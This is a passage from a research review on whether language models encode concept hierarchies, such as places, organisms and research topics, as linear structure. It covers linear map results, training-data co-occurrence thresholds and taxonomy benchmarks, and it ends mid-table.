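The models are Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. In each domain, each branch directly below the root goes entirely to either training or testing. All results are averages over five random draws of the eight examples.

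### Results

The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over depths. The SVM (support vector machine) is a standard linear probe. "Averaging" uses the mean hidden state of a parent's children as its direction.

| Domain | Accuracy: map | SVM | Averaging | Causality: map | SVM | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
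| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The map did best in every domain on both measures, even though the SVM had an advantage. An SVM cannot predict a parent that is absent from its training data, so that data included some of the test items.

Averaging is a weaker baseline than it looks, because hidden states tend to share a large component and averaging keeps it. If the averages for two parents are (10, 1) and (10, −1), rescaling each to length 1 leaves a difference of length 0.2 between them, whereas two perpendicular vectors of length 1 would differ by 1.4. An edit along this difference may fail just because it is small.

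Accuracy here is measured for each link separately. When the map for cities placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, the chain still received credit for Eastern Asia, because the next map starts from the hidden state of "China". Complete chains would score lower. If each of two links were right 72% of the time and errors were independent, both would be right 52% of the time.

### The low organism score of Qwen3 14B

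The gap mentioned earlier between Qwen3 14B's organism accuracy (0.80) and its causality score (0.12) was measured on the items that all four models knew. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's predictions may not be linear, but their results with a different prompt point to another explanation.

The main experiments use a multiple-choice prompt, which gives an item, a list of possible parents and a space for the answer, after five solved examples. The alternative is a plain sentence such as "dog is a", after five completed sentences. These are the causality scores for organisms with both prompts:

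| Model | Multiple choice: map | Averaging | Sentence: map | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

With the sentence prompt, Qwen3 14B's score rises to 0.47, and plain averaging does slightly better at 0.54. Plain averaging adds the difference between two averages, which is also a linear edit, so a linear direction does influence this model's answers. In the multiple-choice prompt, the correct parent appears between the item and the answer, which may make the answer harder to shift.

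In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) also find that such results depend on the prompt and the method. They criticize the averaged Jacobian as a crude approximation and instead train a probe to reproduce the probabilities a model would give if asked the question. With this probe, they found linear structure in Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B that the Jacobian method had missed, and rephrasing the question had varied effects. A low score from Sakata and colleagues' method is therefore weak evidence that a hierarchy isn't linear in a model.

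### Dimensions, transfer and shape

Sakata and colleagues varied the rank of the inverse to see how many dimensions the method needs. Scores peaked at ranks of about 150 to 250, in models whose hidden states have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. They conclude that hierarchical information occupies a fairly small subspace. A small subspace is probably not unique to hierarchies, because Chanin and colleagues found a peak near rank 200 in Llama 2 7B with a mixture of ordinary relations, including superlatives of adjectives.

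They also fitted a map in one domain and used it in another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the causality score dropped sharply, and for some pairs of domains almost no edit worked. So a direction from the people map may help identify a city's country even if editing along that direction doesn't change the country the model gives.

The accuracy may be high partly because the test provides much of the information needed to answer. Even with a map fitted on people, the direction for Japan is still computed from the hidden state of "Japan", and the test compares it only with directions for other countries. If the hidden states of "Osaka" and "Japan" share something that the map preserves, Japan can score highest for Osaka.

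Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, used a stricter test, in which the map's output had to yield the right word from the whole vocabulary. They applied the map for each of 47 relations to the subjects of all the others. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several transferred with scores above 0.7, mainly between relations that shared a broad property such as gender or country. In one transfer unrelated to meaning, the map for a word's first letter also produced superlatives, probably because "brightest" begins with the same token as "bright". They conclude that the maps extract broad properties of the subject and do not encode distinct relations. If so, a map from Osaka to Japan may be a general "which country" map that does not represent levels of the hierarchy.

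How well a map works also depends on depth in the hierarchy. In *言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念*, an earlier paper in Japanese by the same team, 坂田, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) fitted maps at one depth and applied them at other depths of the same hierarchy. For the upper links, accuracy was high whichever depth the map came from. Edits usually worked best at the depth where the team had fitted the map, and the loss from using a map from another depth was greater further down the tree. This is evidence against a single "is a kind of" direction that works at every level.

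Sakata and colleagues compared the subspaces directly by measuring the overlap between the r input directions that each map uses most. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random 160-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 160/4,096, or 0.04. The overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them, in line with the failed edits.

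The paper's main claim is that the hierarchies nevertheless have a similar shape across domains. In two-dimensional plots, the parent directions cluster by branch, such as Africa or Asia, and spread out by depth within each branch. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes numerically using persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records the radius at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. Two sets of points with similar records have a similar shape even if they lie in different parts of the space. The average distance between the records of two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between those of a hierarchy and of nouns sampled from ordinary texts such as film reviews.

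In this comparison, the points for the hierarchies are parent directions that were put through a low-rank inverse, averaged and rescaled to length 1, while those for the ordinary nouns are hidden states taken straight from the model. The extra processing affects how far apart the points are, so it could account for some of the gap. Arbitrary groups of nouns put through the same steps would make a fairer baseline.

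### What the knowledge filter removes

Sakata and colleagues applied their knowledge filter before any of these tests, using the multiple-choice prompt. The table shows what remained for Llama 3.1 8B at the two lowest levels.

| Domain | Narrowest items | Kept | Level above | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 27,971 | 25,037 (90%) | 263 | 168 (64%) |
| Research topics | 4,464 | 1,959 (44%) | 219 | 140 (64%) |
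| People | 224 | 202 (90%) | 35 | 33 (94%) |
| Organizations | 235 | 196 (83%) | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Organisms | 461 | 389 (84%) | 87 | 48 (55%) |

With the filter, the method tests only whether a hierarchy is linear where the model knows it. Knowing the facts doesn't guarantee linearity, as the chief executives in GPT-J show. But the filtered result doesn't measure how well a model represents a whole field. If the map failed on every item that the filter removed, its accuracy over all the animals would be about 0.84 × 0.72, or 0.61. For research topics it would be 0.44 × 0.52, or 0.23. The reported gap of 0.20 between the two domains would almost double.

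The score may not show that rare terms were filtered out. Suppose a model has a good linear representation of 90 common diseases and none of 90 rare ones, and cannot name the parents of the rare ones. The filter removes the rare diseases, and the test reports a nearly perfect linear hierarchy. A hierarchy of 180 common diseases, all represented equally well, would get the same score.

An item can also pass the filter when the model hasn't learned the answer. Suppose a model has learned the parents of 30% of the research topics and picks at random among five options for the rest. It will get 30% + 14% = 44% right, the share that Llama 3.1 8B kept, and nearly a third of the items that pass will be correct by chance. For the animals, the same calculation gives about one in twenty. Chanin and colleagues, who also removed wrongly answered items, report that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father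 of almost any invented person called Eastwood, so a right answer may depend only on the name. Items answered correctly by chance lower the scores of the less familiar domain, since the hidden state may contain nothing for the map to find.

The choice of items can greatly affect the causality score. When Sakata and colleagues kept the prompt the same but tested only items that all four models knew, the score of Llama 3.1 8B for research topics fell from 0.35 to 0.12, while its accuracy hardly changed.

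### Do the scores separate specialist from everyday categories?

The results only partly favor everyday categories. People and organizations score highest, followed by organisms, and research topics score lowest. But places, which are as everyday as people, score 0.04 below organisms in accuracy. That difference is smaller than the variation between random draws of the examples, which had a standard deviation of 0.07 for organisms.

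The number of possible parents predicts the order of accuracy better. After filtering, the narrowest items have 18 possible parents for organizations, 33 for people, 48 for organisms, 140 for research topics and 168 for places. Accuracy falls in that order, except that places do better than research topics. The held-out branches contain only some of these parents, but the pattern fits the idea that having more possible parents makes the task harder.

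Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar effect in OLMo 3 7B. Linear maps did better than predicted for relations with a handful of possible answers, such as the gender of a first name, and worse for relations with hundreds, such as a person's father. They based their predictions on the subject's hidden state in the neutral prompt "is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. Across 28 relations, the more readily this state yielded the right answer, the better the linear map worked, with a rank correlation of 0.74. LeBron James is known for basketball, but few people would say that a dog is known for belonging to Carnivora. A specialist parent such as Carnivora may therefore score lower just because it isn't the first thing associated with its children, even if the model has stored the link.

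Averaging over depths adds to the difficulty. For organizations, the upper link had only 18 items before the split into training and test branches and has at most six possible parents, yet it counts as much in the average as the lower link, which had 196 items. Places and topics have a third link, which adds many more possible parents.

Names also hint at the parent class more strongly in some domains than in others. "Automotive company" contains the name of its parent, "Company", and "Eastern Asia" contains "Asia", but "Carnivora" does not contain "Mammal". Hernandez and colleagues tested for such effects by fitting their map to the subject's starting vector, before the model had processed it. That map did poorly, so word identity alone was not enough for the relations they studied. Running the same check at each depth would show how much of the 0.93 for organizations comes from the word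 "company".

The hierarchies also differ in how their items were chosen. GPT-5 proposed the people and organizations, and a language model is likely to propose famous examples of typical categories. The research topics come from OpenAlex, whose scheme has some debatable placements. In one error that Sakata and colleagues list, the map assigned computer science to the social sciences. OpenAlex counts it among the physical sciences, but many universities would put it in neither group.

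Differences of this size also occur between everyday domains. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted linear maps with many more examples per relation and scored them by the rank of the correct answer, with 1 for first place and ½ for second. The average score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Expert knowledge is therefore not needed to explain a gap of 0.2 between research topics and organisms.

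Even the organism hierarchy is only partly made up of specialist terms. Its lowest level has everyday words such as "dog", "lizard" and "sparrow", and the Latin names are one level up. The link from dog to Carnivora therefore tests whether a model connects an everyday word to a specialist category. Only the link from Carnivora to mammal starts from a specialist term. The filter left 48 of 87 groups for that link, and the researchers had to divide those between training and testing.

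## How often terms must appear together before a linear map forms

The linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues worked for over 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for fewer than 30% of stars and their constellations. To find out why, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied the training text in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They found that a map usually works if its subjects and objects appear together often enough. Many specialist terms rarely appear, so their rarity could explain a low score on a specialist hierarchy, even if the model stores that hierarchy no differently.

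### Counting pairs in the training data

Merullo and colleagues needed models with public training data, so they used OLMo and GPT-J. OLMo is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on a collection of about two trillion tokens called Dolma. Its developers also release checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. The researchers used eight checkpoints each of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, the earliest after 41 billion tokens and the last after two trillion. For GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile, they used the finished model.

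They took the 25 factual relations in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, which cover 10,488 different subjects and objects, and dropped one from the analysis because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". For OLMo, they counted a co-occurrence whenever both terms appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. For GPT-J, they could only count co-occurrences within whole documents, which gives slightly higher numbers. Neither method requires the text to state the relation, so a report on a tennis match in Paris that mentions France would count as a co-occurrence of "Paris" and "France".

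They fitted each map on eight examples, as Hernandez and colleagues had, but did not filter out examples that the model answered wrongly. Those examples worked as well as correct ones, which let them use the same eight at every checkpoint, even though later checkpoints answered more questions correctly.

They scored the maps by causality, testing whether a map could be used to edit the model's answer, such as changing Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar. They preferred this to counting how often a map agrees with the model, because an early checkpoint may give the same word for nearly every subject, and a map that always produces that word would score very well.

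### The threshold

Causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). How often texts mention "Japan" and "Tokyo" together therefore matters more than how often they mention either one.

Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality is above 0.9. The table shows how many co-occurrences the average relation required to exceed that threshold.

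| Model | Co-occurrences | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 | 7.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 | 7.6 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 | 8.4 |

The paper's abstract swaps the first two figures. The counts are round numbers on the logarithmic scale of the paper's plots, so it is better to read them as about 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The smaller OLMo needs more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one. This may be an effect of size, but three models are too few to establish that.

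The threshold held at every stage of training. Relations that had passed it after 41 billion tokens, 2% of the full run, were very likely to have a good linear map by then. Whether a map forms apparently depends on how often the pairs have appeared in training, not on how long the model has trained on other data.

According to the abstract, linear maps form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold. Nearly every relation above it has a good map, as do some relations below it. The paper's conclusion, however, states that relations below the threshold will not yield such maps, which is hard to reconcile with "not exclusively". If the abstract's weaker claim is right, a working map in a rare hierarchy is unsurprising, and a failed one is weak evidence about how the model stores the hierarchy.

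The threshold is also an average across all the pairs in a relation, as the workshop version, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, states. Each relation has one map, one score and one average count. Nobody has shown that an individual pair needs 2,000 co-occurrences, and the map may work for a rare pair if the relation's other pairs are common.

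The relation between stars and constellations is the most like a specialist hierarchy, because many unusual names belong to a limited set of groups. A star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data. Given five solved examples, the model names the right constellation for 84% of the stars, but causality is only 44%. A knowledge filter would keep most of these stars, so it doesn't solve the problem of rarity. In most other relations, accuracy and causality were close by the end of training, differing by 11 percentage points on average.

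### How far to trust it

The evidence is a correlation across two dozen relations, and frequent relations differ from rare ones in other ways, such as more often being about countries. Merullo and colleagues also leave open whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to find with current methods. The threshold could partly reflect the method, since Valer and colleagues' trained probe found linear structure that the Jacobian method had missed.

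There seems to be no direct replication. A September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists this paper as the only empirical analysis of when linear representations occur. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent check. It covers 70 relations in eleven models. For each relation, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could read the answers. They then replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra", and trained the model on some of the new pairs, such as Paris and crab. If the original relation had been easy to read linearly, the model tended to give the right new word for items left out of training too.

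Within each model, the correlation between linear readability and this generalization was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often the subjects occur in training text, how well the model knew the relation, and the numbers of subjects and answers. So relations with equally common subjects can still differ in how linear they are, and this affects what the model can learn next. The result limits how much frequency can explain, but it doesn't contradict the threshold, because Mehri and Schütze controlled for subject frequency and not co-occurrence, which was the stronger predictor in the earlier study.

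### A common pair and a rare one

This example compares the pair "dog" and "mammal" with the pair "Ptomaphagus" and "Leiodidae", a genus of small beetles and its family. The counts are assumed, not measured, and are for a collection of two trillion tokens divided into a billion sequences.

| Number of sequences | dog, mammal | Ptomaphagus, Leiodidae |
|---|---|---|
| With the child | 2,000,000 | 500 |
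| With the parent | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| With both, by chance | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| With both, assumed | 40,000 | 250 |
| Assumed count divided by chance | 40 | 250,000 |

The dog pair's count is 20 times the threshold for OLMo-7B, and the beetle pair's is an eighth of it. Two terms can't appear together more often than the rarer one appears, so even if every text on Ptomaphagus named its family, the pair would appear together only 500 times. A genus found in fewer than 2,000 sequences stays below the threshold even if they all name its family.

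Relative to chance, though, the beetle pair appears together far more often than the dog pair. Nava and Wyart's measure M depends only on this ratio. Applied to whole sequences instead of their 16-word windows, M is 1.90 for the dog pair and almost exactly 2, its maximum, for the beetle pair. Their theory therefore suggests a clear hierarchy in the vectors for both pairs, whereas the threshold predicts a reliable map only for relations made up of pairs like dog and mammal. The two predictions may be compatible, since a model could need many examples to learn even a very close association. But they differ enough that a researcher who compares rare terms with common ones should report both the raw count and its ratio to chance.

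The average co-occurrence count can be above the threshold even when most pairs are below it. Suppose a test has nine pairs with 250 co-occurrences each and one with 40,000. The mean is 4,225, well above OLMo-7B's threshold, although nine of the ten pairs are far below it. The geometric mean is only about 415.

### Counts for specialist terms

Some counts are available for medicine. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) estimated how many documents in Dolma use a medical abbreviation in its clinical sense and compared this with how often the abbreviation occurs in MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital discharge notes.

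| Abbreviation | Meaning | Documents in Dolma | Uses in hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 6,457 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 1,824 |

How often doctors use a term is a poor guide to how often it appears in the text that models learn from. Terms that doctors write every day can be almost absent from that text, while a fairly rare brain tumor is mentioned widely on the web. Of the ten abbreviations for which Jia and colleagues list counts, seven appear in fewer than 2,000 Dolma documents.

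Linked pairs of terms are rarer still. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) took about 102,000 links from SNOMED CT, such as the one between a disease and its treatment, and counted how many documents in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, contain both terms. About 85% of the links had fewer than 10 such documents, and only 701 (0.7%) had 1,000 or more. General models can also learn about diseases from text outside PubMed, so the true counts will be higher. But for most links they would have to be more than a hundred times higher to reach even GPT-J's threshold.

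The evidence for animals is only indirect. In *Distilling Named Entity Recognition Models for Endangered Species from Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 provided information on 147 of 151 endangered birds but only 74 of 150 arthropods, the group that includes insects. GPT-4 is an old model, and whether a model answers is a crude measure of what its training data covered. Still, the contrast suggests that tests on bird families and beetle families could give very different results for reasons unrelated to taxonomy.

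Training text covers everyday vocabulary better. *Constructing Taxonomies from Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that over 97% of the terms in a WordNet test set occurred at least once in the training text of BERT, an early language model. Links involving the missing terms were not much harder for the model, so rarity doesn't always hurt performance, though clues in the terms' names may have helped.

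### Adding a taxonomy to a model

Researchers have to change the training text to find out whether coverage causes the structure. The 2026 paper *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* did this for relations and their inverses (if Anna is Ben's parent, Ben is Anna's child). GPT-2, a small model, completed 6% of inverse relations correctly before further training on artificial examples, 38% after 30,000 examples and 99% after 50,000. More exposure clearly improved the answers, but these scores don't measure the model's vectors.

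In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) did look at the vectors. They invented eight entities with names such as "bisder" and "ruper" and arranged them in a tree of two groups of four, each split into two pairs. The entities differ only in their properties, which are also invented phrases. Entities in the same pair share six properties, those in the same group but different pairs share four, and those in different groups share two. The training text consists of sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly" and contains no names for the pairs or groups, so a model can learn the categories only from the shared properties.

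The team continued training a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a later model in the OLMo family, for 10,000 steps. In the first 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 sequences in every batch were about the invented entities and the other 28 were ordinary text. The team then took the hidden state from layer 8 of 16 at the end of each name and ran a clustering procedure that joins the eight entities into four pairs and the pairs into two groups of four.

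The clusters did not match the tree before the additional training, but they matched it exactly afterward. The procedure always produces a tree of this shape, so only the placement of the entities is informative. Eight entities can be placed in such a tree in 315 ways, and only one is correct. The clusters from Pythia 160M, a much smaller model from another family, matched the tree almost exactly.

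The model also used the categories. After it learned a new property for one entity, it gave that property a higher probability for the other member of the pair than properties learned for entities elsewhere in the tree. This difference disappeared in a model trained without the shared properties. Since the names were meaningless beforehand, neither earlier knowledge nor a name cue can explain the result. This is much better evidence than a correlation would be that text about a taxonomy can cause a model to represent it.

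The invented categories have no names, so child and parent never appear together, yet the tree still forms. This complicates the idea of counting how often pairs appear together. Siblings share properties, but they appear together no more often than other entities do, because the sequences list all the entities in random order. By analogy, a model might group Ptomaphagus with related beetles because texts describe them in similar terms, even if it has rarely seen the family name "Leiodidae". Clustering could then find the group even if a linear map to the family name failed.

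Every entity in this experiment appeared with each of its properties in every batch, or at least 5,000 times in total, a little above the threshold for OLMo-1B. When the researchers tried sparser schedules, the models failed to memorize even the individual facts. Once the extra text stopped, both the facts and the preference for siblings faded within a few hundred steps. Merullo and colleagues found that the timing of co-occurrences in training doesn't matter, but they studied natural text, where terms like "France" keep recurring. A beetle named in a handful of documents early in training may be learned less well than its total count suggests.

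The two studies also found different effects of model size. OLMo-7B needed fewer co-occurrences than OLMo-1B to form a good map, but given the same invented text, larger models extended properties to siblings less strongly than smaller ones did. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize the individual facts so quickly that they have less need for categories. The results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities, but they make it unsafe to assume that a larger model will need less text to learn a specialist hierarchy.

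Besides coverage, earlier learning can also be an obstacle. A model that first learned one grouping of the eight entities learned a conflicting grouping less well than a model that started fresh. Models may have the same difficulty learning a specialist classification where everyday language already groups things differently.

Results from a constructed taxonomy don't establish how much text a real one needs. The study used eight entities in a perfectly balanced tree, while a beetle family can have hundreds of genera, uncertain placements and several names for the same animal. The study didn't vary the number of exposures to look for a threshold, and rare terms in real text don't appear in every batch. It also didn't fit a linear map or edit a hidden state, so it shows only that vectors come to cluster by category, which is a weaker property than hierarchical linearity.

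### Matching for frequency

If a linear probe fails on beetle families, the model may store them in a non-linear way, or its training data may have contained too little about them. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can also fail on linearly stored information if the model packs many features into the same dimensions. A low score alone can't distinguish these three cases.

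The mix of common and rare terms can also, by itself, produce a gap in scores between two hierarchies. Suppose the score depends only on frequency and is 0.9 for common pairs and 0.4 for rare ones. An everyday test in which 80% of the pairs are common will score 0.80, and a specialist test in which 10% are common will score 0.45. The gap of 0.35 comes entirely from the mix of items, though it could be mistaken for a difference in specialist knowledge.

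A researcher could match the everyday and specialist pairs by counting how often each child appears with its parent in a public text collection such as Dolma, sorting the pairs into bands by count, and taking equally many of each kind from every band. Each band needs its own map, because a map fitted on pairs from all bands might work well only because of the common pairs. Both kinds should also have the same number of possible parents, since that number seems to affect accuracy. If the specialist pairs still score lower within a band, co-occurrence can't be the reason.

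Studies in other areas have used parts of this design. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025), which examines how models learn the identifiers of biomedical terms, ranked identifiers by their frequency in PubMed Central, divided them into 20 bands and drew 10 from each. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) runs the same grammar tests with common and rare words. With the rarest words, average accuracy over seven models fell from 80.4% to 65.8% on one test of passive sentences, but it hardly changed on a test of causative verbs (73.8% and 74.1%). The paper attributes such differences to an interaction between rarity and how particular words can be used. Hierarchies whose terms were matched on frequency would still differ in similar ways. For example, the word "aardwolf" and the name of a beetle genus might be equally rare in text, but only the genus name is Latin and splits into many tokens.

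Most of the matching will have to use rare terms, because Yi and colleagues' 701 frequent links are spread over 21 kinds of relation. That is about 33 links per relation, barely enough to fit a map and test it. WordNet has plenty of obscure nouns that could be matched with specialist terms.

A simple search can overcount a term that has other meanings. "Cancer" is a genus of crabs, for example, but most matches would be about the disease. For ambiguous abbreviations, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o check up to 500 documents for the intended meaning and scaled the count accordingly. The same method would work for genus names. Many species also have both a common and a scientific name. A researcher testing the scientific name should count that name, because text about "dogs" doesn't necessarily teach a model much about "Canis familiaris".

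Most models' training data is secret, so outsiders can't count how often terms appear in it. Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate term frequency from the quality of a linear map. Their method, trained on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, estimated an object's frequency to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. It was least accurate for the kind of terms a specialist test would most need it for. For the star Arcturus and its constellation, Boötes, it estimated that "Boötes" occurs 974,550 times in GPT-J's training data, but the actual count was 2,817.

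## What models can say about general and specialist taxonomies

Researchers can question a model about a term even if they can't count how often it appears in the training data. Several benchmarks do this for whole taxonomies, with questions such as whether Sinitic is a type of Sino-Tibetan language. The answers show which terms a model can place in a taxonomy when asked, which is useful to know before studying how its vectors represent them. But the scores depend heavily on how the questions are designed.

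### Ten taxonomies in one benchmark

*Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* introduced TaxoGlimpse, a benchmark covering ten taxonomies. They range from eBay's shopping categories to the NCBI taxonomy, which genetic databases use to name organisms. To rank the taxonomies from common to specialized, the researchers searched Google for 100 random names from each and compared the average number of results.

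The true-or-false questions are about the parents of entries sampled from every level below the root. For the plant genus *Verbascum*, a true statement names its real family, Scrophulariaceae, and a false one names another family. In the easy set, the wrong family can come from anywhere in the taxonomy, such as Felidae, the cats. In the hard set, it is a sibling of the real family, such as the mint family, which belongs to the same order. The model can answer yes, no or "I don't know". A multiple-choice set offers the real parent and three of its siblings.

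The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4 answered correctly.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Entries | Easy | Hard | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | products | 595 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 94.7 |
| Google | products | 5,595 | 96.2 | 85.7 | 93.2 |
| Amazon | products | 43,814 | 87.9 | 80.6 | 84.9 |
| Schema.org | types of web data | 1,346 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 90.7 |
| ACM CCS | computing research | 2,113 | 86.0 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
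| GeoNames | geographical features | 689 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Glottolog | languages | 11,969 | 71.0 | 62.6 | 68.3 |
| ICD-10-CM | diseases | 4,523 | 96.4 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| OAE | adverse medical events | 9,547 | 86.6 | 82.2 | 90.0 |
| NCBI | organisms | 2,190,125 | 78.9 | 65.3 | 70.1 |

Scores were generally lower for specialist taxonomies, but GPT-4 did about as well on diseases as on eBay's products. The paper attributes this to ICD codes also appearing in many non-medical texts, such as those about insurance billing. For adverse events, it notes that the names of child categories often resemble those of their parents.

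In most of the taxonomies, accuracy fell from root to leaf. In the NCBI taxonomy, most models scored slightly above chance at the middle levels but much better on the last link, from species to genus, where the species name contains the genus name. Scores for adverse events also rose toward the leaves, where the names overlap most.

The researchers tried three prompting styles: the plain question, the question after five solved examples, and the question followed by "Let's think step by step." The style made little difference for the best models. For weaker ones, it mostly changed how often they answered "I don't know".

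Newer models have long since replaced all eighteen that the study tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The scores are therefore little evidence of how current models would perform, but they are still useful for seeing how question design affects a result.

### Refusals and guesses

TaxoGlimpse's accuracy counts "I don't know" as a failure. This changes the ranking of models on the hard NCBI questions:

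| Model | Right | "I don't know" | Right when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 1.1% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4 | 65.3% | 13.2% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.9% | 45.6% | 82.5% |

Claude 3 Opus scored below the 50% expected from guessing, but when it answered, it was right more often than the other two models. The last column isn't a fair ranking either, because Claude may have declined the hardest questions. To compare what models know, researchers have to report both numbers or make every model answer every question.

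Scores also depend on how often a guess succeeds. Flan-T5-11B, an older Google model that never answered "I don't know", scored 63.3% on the hard yes/no questions about organisms and 55.0% on the multiple-choice ones. If it had learned some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, a score of 63.3% with two options would mean it had learned 27% of the answers. A score of 55.0% with four options would mean it had learned 40%, so the lower score would be evidence of more knowledge. Real guesses are rarely random, though, because a model can often rule out some of the options.

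### How easy wrong options inflate a score

Wrong options are easiest to rule out near the root of a taxonomy. Suppose a model can name the phylum of 40% of animals and can identify the rest only as animals. For a beetle, the right answer is Arthropoda. If the three wrong options are phyla of plants, fungi and bacteria, the model can exclude them all because a beetle is an animal, and it will score 100% on such questions. If the wrong options are Mollusca, Annelida and Chordata, which are all animal phyla, the same model has to choose at random for 60% of the animals and will score 40% + 15% = 55%.

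TaxoGlimpse's hard set doesn't solve this problem at the top of a hierarchy. The real parent there is a root, so the hard and easy sets both take their false parents from the other roots. GeoNames has only two levels, so all its questions are of this kind, and 15 of the 18 models scored the same on both sets. Further down, the hard set's false parents are siblings of the real one and are harder to rule out. Some of the decline from root to leaf may therefore occur because the wrong options are closer to the right one.

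*MedConceptsQA* (Ben Shoham and Rappoport, 2024) gives models a medical code and four descriptions, one of them correct, and varies only how far the wrong descriptions are from the correct one in the hierarchy. The wrong descriptions belong to random codes in the easy set, codes three to five steps away in the medium set, and codes two steps away, such as siblings, in the hard set. On ICD-9-CM, an older American version of the ICD, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% on the easy set to 65% on the medium set and 47% on the hard set. The codes themselves probably helped with the easy questions. Siblings such as S46.211D and S46.212A share their first few characters, so a model that knows only roughly what those characters stand for can reject most random descriptions.

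The taxonomic distance between right and wrong options matters less for models that are already accurate on the material. Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, gave five models multiple-choice questions about the classification of 21,955 species, from kingdom to family. They averaged 98.0% with random wrong options and 91.8% with closely related ones, so the closer options roughly quadrupled the error rate. For GPT-4.1, the best of the five, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 96.9%.

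A model can score well near the root of a taxonomy by giving the most common answer, even when it has no options to choose from. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, showed photographs of organisms to 18 open-weight models and asked for their classification. Half of the images were of chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so always answering "Chordata" would score 50% at that level, but three of the models scored lower.

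On average, the models named the right phylum for 72.5% of the images and the right class for 54.5%. Relative to always guessing the most common answer, though, they did slightly better on class, where such guessing would score only 10%. They achieved 49% of the possible improvement over guessing for class and 45% for phylum. Their performance did decline at the species level, where they gave the right scientific name for only 12.3% of the images. Guessing explains little of this drop, because its score falls only from 10% for class to 0.5% for species.

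The choice of organisms can matter even more than the format. *BIOSPARK* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 to write out the classification of 90 organisms without offering any options. GPT-4 named the right family for 94% and the right class for all 90. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well, although in TaxoGlimpse it got only 49.5% of the hard yes/no questions about organisms right. Kang and colleagues had chosen organisms whose Wikipedia articles include a complete classification, whereas TaxoGlimpse sampled from the more than two million entries in the NCBI taxonomy.

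### Common and rare entries in newer models

By 2026 the best models had almost nothing left to learn from a plant taxonomy textbook. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Long-Tail Plant Taxonomic Knowledge with PTTB-600* (2026) tested 31 models or run modes, such as the same model with and without extended reasoning, on 600 questions in Chinese. The models had no access to the web. The benchmark has 200 general questions, 300 ordinary specialized ones and 100 on rare material. These are the scores of the best three:

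| Model | General (200) | Specialized (300) | Rare (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 200 | 297 | 90 |
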